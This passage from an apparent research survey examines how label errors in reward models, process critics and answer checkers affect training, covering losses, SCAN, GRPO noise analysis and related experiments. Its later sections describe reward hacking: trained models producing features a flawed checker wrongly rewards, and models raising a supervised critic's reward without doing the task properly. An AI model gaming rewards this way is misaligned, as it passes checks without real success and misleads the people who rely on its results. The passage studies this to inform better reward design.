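The version without a margin trained on slightly less data (390,000 solutions instead of 440,000), but that hardly explains a drop of 8 to 11 points on the first two models. With the same 390,000 solutions, a margin of 4 gave 44.6, 37.4 and 48.2. Comparing steps alone is therefore not enough to beat cross-entropy, and the size of the margin matters at least as much.

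One of Li and Li's tests is directly relevant to label noise. Math-Shepherd marks every step after the first error as wrong, without anyone having checked those steps. When the loss also ranked the steps marked wrong against each other, as the theory recommends, it scored 40.2, 34.8 and 46.0 with a margin of 4. Leaving out those comparisons raised the scores by two to four points. Li and Li did not vary the error rate, so their results do not show whether the ranking loss tolerates wrong labels better than cross-entropy does.

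A later paper, *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), gives less favourable results. It proposes a critic that reads solutions both forwards and backwards, and compares it with ordinary critics trained on Math-Shepherd with the same three losses. For the ordinary critics, ranking loss beat cross-entropy in 17 of 18 combinations of critic, solution writer and test set. But its average accuracy was 44.5%, only slightly above the 44.3% for squared error, while cross-entropy averaged 41.7%. Squared error compares each step's score with a fixed target, so most of the gain over cross-entropy did not require a relative loss. Squared error may do better than cross-entropy because it is bounded and so is less affected by confidently wrong labels, though the study did not test this.

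The order changed when the critics had to find the first wrong step in ProcessBench. Averaged over its four parts, cross-entropy had an F1 of 28.7, ranking 23.8 and squared error 21.3. The test covered only one small model, and ranking beat cross-entropy on the easiest part. Li and Li show a solution in which the estimate from their ranking critic drops from 0.48 to 0.004 at the first error, while the estimate from the cross-entropy critic declines gradually. The ProcessBench averages suggest that this example is not typical.

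### Soft labels only near the error

Ding and colleagues designed SCAN around two patterns they had found in the label errors. Labels are less reliable on problems that the completing model rarely solves, and on other problems they tend to place the solution's mistake slightly too late. SCAN therefore selects problems that the model solves fairly often. It treats solutions with the right answer as correct throughout and generates completions only for solutions with a wrong answer.

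In those solutions, SCAN finds the first step from which all eight completions fail. The true error is probably close by, so the two steps before this one get soft labels, while earlier steps get hard labels. Each soft label is the success rate from that step divided by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. Suppose two of eight completions succeed from a step. If the model solves the whole problem 80% of the time, the step has made success much less likely, and its label is $0.25/0.8 = 0.31$. If the model solves it only 25% of the time, the step has not reduced the chance of success, and its label is 1. Dividing by the overall success rate removes much of the effect of the problem's difficulty, which remains in an ordinary soft label.

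A model with 1.5 billion parameters labelled 101,000 solutions in this way, and two other models labelled 97,000 more. A 7-billion-parameter critic trained on these labels reached an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the same model trained on human labels from PRM800K and 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd. In best-of-8, the new critic scored 70.1%, against 69.3% for the PRM800K critic and 68.7% for choosing the most common answer. The paper also reports a rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained model acting as a judge, so the rise does not measure the benefit of removing noise.

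Varying the number of steps with soft labels gives better evidence for the design. Using soft labels for two steps gave a good balance. The critic quickly overfitted the noise when all labels were hard, and it also did worse with soft labels at every step. Dividing by the model's success rate improved results further.

A weakness on difficult problems doesn't show up in the average F1. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions in which each critic found the first error, and the percentage of correct solutions it recognised as correct.

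| Problems | SCAN, flawed | SCAN, correct | PRM800K, flawed | PRM800K, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.9 | 90.7 | 53.1 | 95.3 |
| MATH (competitions) | 58.6 | 73.6 | 48.0 | 90.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.2 | 47.8 | 35.7 | 87.3 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 37.8 | 53.1 | 29.8 | 86.3 |

On the two olympiad sets, the SCAN critic wrongly reported errors in about half of the correct solutions. A critic that has learned to predict failure would make this mistake, because success is uncertain on such problems even when every step is right. SCAN's lead in average F1 comes entirely from the two easier sets.

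### Correcting the labels during training

Xie and Xu's team corrects the labels in two stages. They started with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps, and gave each step a hard label based on eight completions. In the first stage, a language model looks for wrong steps that the completing model repaired. It reads each successful completion and checks whether it explicitly corrected the step. If so, the completion counts as a failure.

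In the second stage, the critic trains on the corrected labels and then scores every step. If its score differs from the label by more than 0.3, the score replaces the label. For example, a step labeled 0 that the critic scores at 0.9 gets a new label of 0.9. Training then repeats with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. Most labels stay hard at first and only the replaced ones become soft, whereas the iterative smoothing method described earlier softens every label.

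| Training | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After the first stage | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After both stages | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The gain in finding errors is large, but choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 75.8%, practically the same as the final critic. The argument for the second stage is also weaker than the results. It assumes that few wrong labels remain, so that when the critic strongly disagrees with a label, the label is usually wrong. But after the first stage, with the judge used for training, the labels still disagreed with people on 31 to 33% of steps in PRM800K. The critic may still be right more often than the labels, because it starts from a model that already knows a lot of mathematics and it averages over many examples. Like iterative smoothing, though, this stage would keep any mistake common enough for the critic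 to learn.

Both methods avoid the 72-billion-parameter judge in Qwen's filter. Qwen's critic of the same size, trained on the filtered data, is still well ahead with an F1 of 73.5, although it used 1.5 million solutions.

### Value critics in reinforcement learning

A value critic predicts the return, which is the total reward still to come. Reinforcement learning uses this prediction to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. If a mathematics problem gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and the chance of success from a step is 30%, a single attempt from that step gives a target of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. These targets vary a lot but are right on average, unlike the labels for a critic that judges correctness.

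Averaging several attempts reduces the variation in the labels. Chen, He and colleagues compared soft labels from eight completions with the alternative that needs the least computation, copying the original solution's result to all its steps. Soft labels did better in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 2.3 points, and tied in the other. The copied labels still produced a useful critic, with a fraction of the computation.

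Many value critics also learn from their own predictions. The target is the next reward plus the critic's estimate for the state that follows, so errors in that estimate enter the target, and the target shifts as the critic changes. With squared error, extreme targets also produce large gradients. If the critic predicts 2, a return of 50 produces a gradient 48 times as large as a return of 3 does.

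*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother et al., 2024) replaces the single number with a set of bins and spreads each target over neighbouring bins. With bins centred at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a target of 0.37 might put 5% of its weight on 0.2, 34% on 0.3, 46% on 0.4 and 14% on 0.5. The critic learns to predict these weights with cross-entropy, and its estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by its predicted probabilities. The gradient for each bin's score is the predicted probability minus the target weight, so it never exceeds 1 in size. The method outperformed squared error on Atari games and robotic manipulation, and the paper attributes the gain mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. But the spread has the same width for every target, so unlike a share of successful completions, it doesn't show how uncertain a particular outcome is.

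## How much do a reward model's label errors harm the system trained on it?

Random label errors often do limited harm, because a reward model averages over many labels and the system trained on its scores averages over many rewards. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the reward model learns the pattern and the trained system can then learn to produce the outputs that the reward model overrates. The error rate alone therefore doesn't show how much harm the errors will do.

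### Wrong labels and wrong rewards

Label errors affect the trained system only by changing the rewards it receives. If annotators flip labels at random, at the same rate for every output, a reward model with enough data still ranks the outputs correctly, as explained earlier. If annotators instead favour long replies, fewer labels may be wrong, but the reward model learns the same preference and applies it to every new reply.

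Labels and rewards can also have different error rates when there is no reward model. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that treats a language model's most common answer to each question as the right one. At the start of training, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly earned no reward. This gap can disappear as training makes the model repeat its most common answers. In one run of this kind, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

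### Uses that need the order and uses that need the size

To pick the best of several outputs for one prompt, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, mainly near the top. Adding a constant to every score or doubling every score doesn't change which output is picked. But the more outputs a developer compares, the more likely the top-scoring one is overrated. A yes-or-no checker also can't rank the answers it accepts, so sampling more answers doesn't make an accepted one more likely to be right.

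Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores. Under RLHF's usual KL penalty, the gap between two replies' scores determines how strongly training favours the better one. If label noise halves every gap, halving the penalty's weight restores the original balance. But if noise shrinks the gaps more on some prompts than on others, no single weight restores the balance on all of them.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reward models that had 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' replies to 200 prompts. The model trained with the most accurate reward model had a net lead of 4 percentage points over the one trained at 75% accuracy and 25 points over the one trained at 65%. The variance of the reward models' scores also fell with accuracy, from 0.194 to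 0.116 to 0.067, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of wrong rankings from that of smaller gaps between scores. An accuracy of 75% is also not safe in general, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than it started.

### The factor J

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage.

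Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a checker has a false positive rate $f$ and a false negative rate $m$, the average reward for an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f + (1-f-m)\,r^* = f + J\,r^*.$$

If a share $p$ of the answers are correct, the group's expected average reward is $f + Jp$. Subtracting this from an answer's expected reward, $f + Jr^*$, cancels $f$ and leaves $J(r^* - p)$, which is the clean signal multiplied by $J = 1 - f - m$. On MATH-500, $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

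*Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that dividing by the standard deviation adds a factor of $\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, making the gradient $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$ times the clean one, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and noisy rewards. The values below are for the two MATH-500 checkers, assuming the same error rates on every question.

| Share of answers that are correct | Rule-based checker | Language model |
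|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The rule-based checker's only errors are false negatives, which weaken the training signal on easy questions but hardly matter on hard ones. The language model's many false positives do the most damage on hard questions, where they outnumber the rewards for correct answers.

### Does noise change the result or only the speed?

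Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how the share of wrong answers changes during GRPO training. If $J$ is positive, the share falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, training pushes the share neither up nor down, and if $J$ is negative, the share rises until nearly all answers are wrong. Random errors that leave $J$ positive therefore slow training but don't change its final result. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, it did switch from getting better to getting worse at about $J = 0$.

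A checker that rejects some correct answers can still slow training considerably. Late in training, the share of wrong answers after $t$ steps falls as $1/t^2$ with a perfect checker but only as $1/t$ with the imperfect one. Reaching a 0.1% share therefore takes about three times as many total steps as reaching 1% with the perfect checker, and ten times as many with the imperfect one.

Noisy rewards can also lower the accuracy that training finally reaches. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves this for training with a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model. In its experiments, random errors with $J = 0.7$ lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.2% to 39.5%, and another's only from 52.8% to 51.0%. Correcting the rewards for known error rates raised these results to 45.2% and 51.7%. Once training subtracts the group average, this correction amounts to dividing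 the advantage by $J$, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. Part of the loss may come from the training set-up, which lacked the usual limit on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring this limit raised one result from training on noisy rewards by about six points.

More computation may not make up for label errors. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small Qwen models trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with random errors added to the rewards. They stayed less accurate than models trained on clean rewards, even when they wrote many more answers per question. False negatives did more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found.

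Task difficulty may explain this conflict. Two checkers both have $J = 0.3$ if one has 60% false positives and 10% false negatives and the other has those rates swapped. On a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, the formula above gives a factor of 0.19 for the first checker and 0.27 for the second. On a question it gets right 90% of the time, the two values swap. Rad and colleagues' model solved only about a fifth of its coding tasks even after training on clean labels, while GSM8K is probably easier for the models that were trained on it. Neither study tested this explanation.

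### Experiments with random errors

In their mathematics experiments, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all answers to a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40% of questions reversed, where the factor $J$ is only 0.2, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero when 30% of questions were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

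The Qwen model may have needed little information from the rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded it for typical reasoning phrases without checking its answers, its accuracy still peaked at 70.2% before declining. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which random rewards raised the accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

One possible reason is that the model had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods using noisy or random rewards fail to transfer from Qwen to Llama and OLMo models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that a model's tolerance of noise depends on how well it already handles the task, and that prior exposure to the test cannot fully explain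 this tolerance. Either way, the small loss at 40% noise is weak evidence about models that must learn something new from their rewards.

The effect also depends on how the errors are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems. Reversing the rewards of a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so reversing a fraction $p$ of groups multiplies the average advantage by $1-2p$. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average test score stayed within a point of the clean result of 0.890, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

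Reversing the rewards of individual answers did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group gives them all a reward of 0, so every advantage is still zero. Reversing only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others 0.38. These false differences cancel out on average, but they make each update noisier.

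### Earlier experiments with noisy preferences

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how noisy comparisons affect DPO. They treated a large reward model's scores as true quality, trained a 770-million-parameter model to write summaries and dialogue, and measured how often its output beat what it wrote before this training.

At noise rates below 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% at a noise rate of 45%, and fell below 50% only when the preferences were completely random. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help, nor did more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Keeping only the comparisons with confident labels helped with some kinds of noise.

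Gao and colleagues compared uniform label flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and random errors in the scores behind the labels. They found that all three did similar damage at the same error rate, and concluded that the rate matters, rather than the type. But none of the three types consistently favoured a feature such as length. The model also learned from a fixed set of replies, so it could not search for errors as it improved.

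### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Suppose two checkers never reject a correct answer and each accept 2% of wrong answers when training starts, so both have $J = 0.98$. The first accepts wrong answers at random, and the second accepts every wrong answer with a certain feature and no others. Under the second checker, an answer with the feature always earns a reward, while other answers earn one only when they are correct, so training makes the feature more common. Once every answer has it, the same checker has a false positive rate of 100% and a $J$ of zero.

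Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems after adding errors to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors mostly just delayed learning. Systematic false negatives did too, because the model learned to avoid what the checker wrongly rejected. Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the feature that the checker wrongly rewarded was compatible with correct answers, accuracy stopped improving too early, since nearly every answer already earned the reward. When the feature interfered with correct answers, accuracy could collapse, in one case to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training without the added errors.

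The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. One pattern of errors caused a collapse, while another with a strictly higher error rate only stopped progress early. Training can reinforce a feature only if it reliably raises the reward and the model sometimes produces it. Gupta and Joshi describe incomplete program tests that inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model couldn't exploit the gaps in the tests.

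Wrong reference answers can also follow a pattern without giving the model a general shortcut. For example, if a reference answer contains a mistake the model often makes, training rewards that mistake. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) built a training set entirely from a model's own wrong answers. Training on it led to MATH-500 accuracy 9 points lower than training on correct answers. An earlier study reported a smaller loss, but at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct. Human errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples of turning a question into a database query, and training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5 to 12% across five models.

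A learned reward model's mistakes are more like these patterned errors than random ones, even if the label errors behind them were random. The reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time, so a model in training can find outputs that the reward model consistently overrates. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, every model trained with a supervised step-level critic learned to raise its reward without doing the task properly. Training with an unsupervised critic succeeded for some models, so the result depends on the critic as well as the model in training.

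### Choosing between a classifier, a ranking model and a graded model

To choose among outputs to the same prompt, a developer can use whichever model orders the best candidates most accurately. That may be a classifier if the labels are very noisy, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments. A filter with a fixed threshold needs scores that mean the same thing for every prompt, so a classifier or a model trained on ratings suits it better. Either one needs a correction if label errors have moved the threshold.

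In reinforcement learning, subtracting the group average removes the arbitrary constant in a ranking model's scores, so the scores don't need a fixed zero. The size of the gaps between scores still matters, which favours graded or soft targets if the grades are reasonably accurate. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes part of this benefit. In a group of two, scores of 0.50 and 0.52 give the same advantages as 0 and 1, so the advantages don't reflect that the replies were nearly equal.

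A yes-or-no checker suits tasks whose answers are definitely right or wrong. Its false positives deserve more attention than its overall accuracy, especially if the wrong answers it accepts have a feature in common. Changing the loss won't remove a preference that most annotators share, because yes-or-no, ranking and graded models all learn it from the labels.

Accurate checks during training can help, but they may need to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to delay progress that would otherwise have stopped early, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the wrongly rewarded feature.
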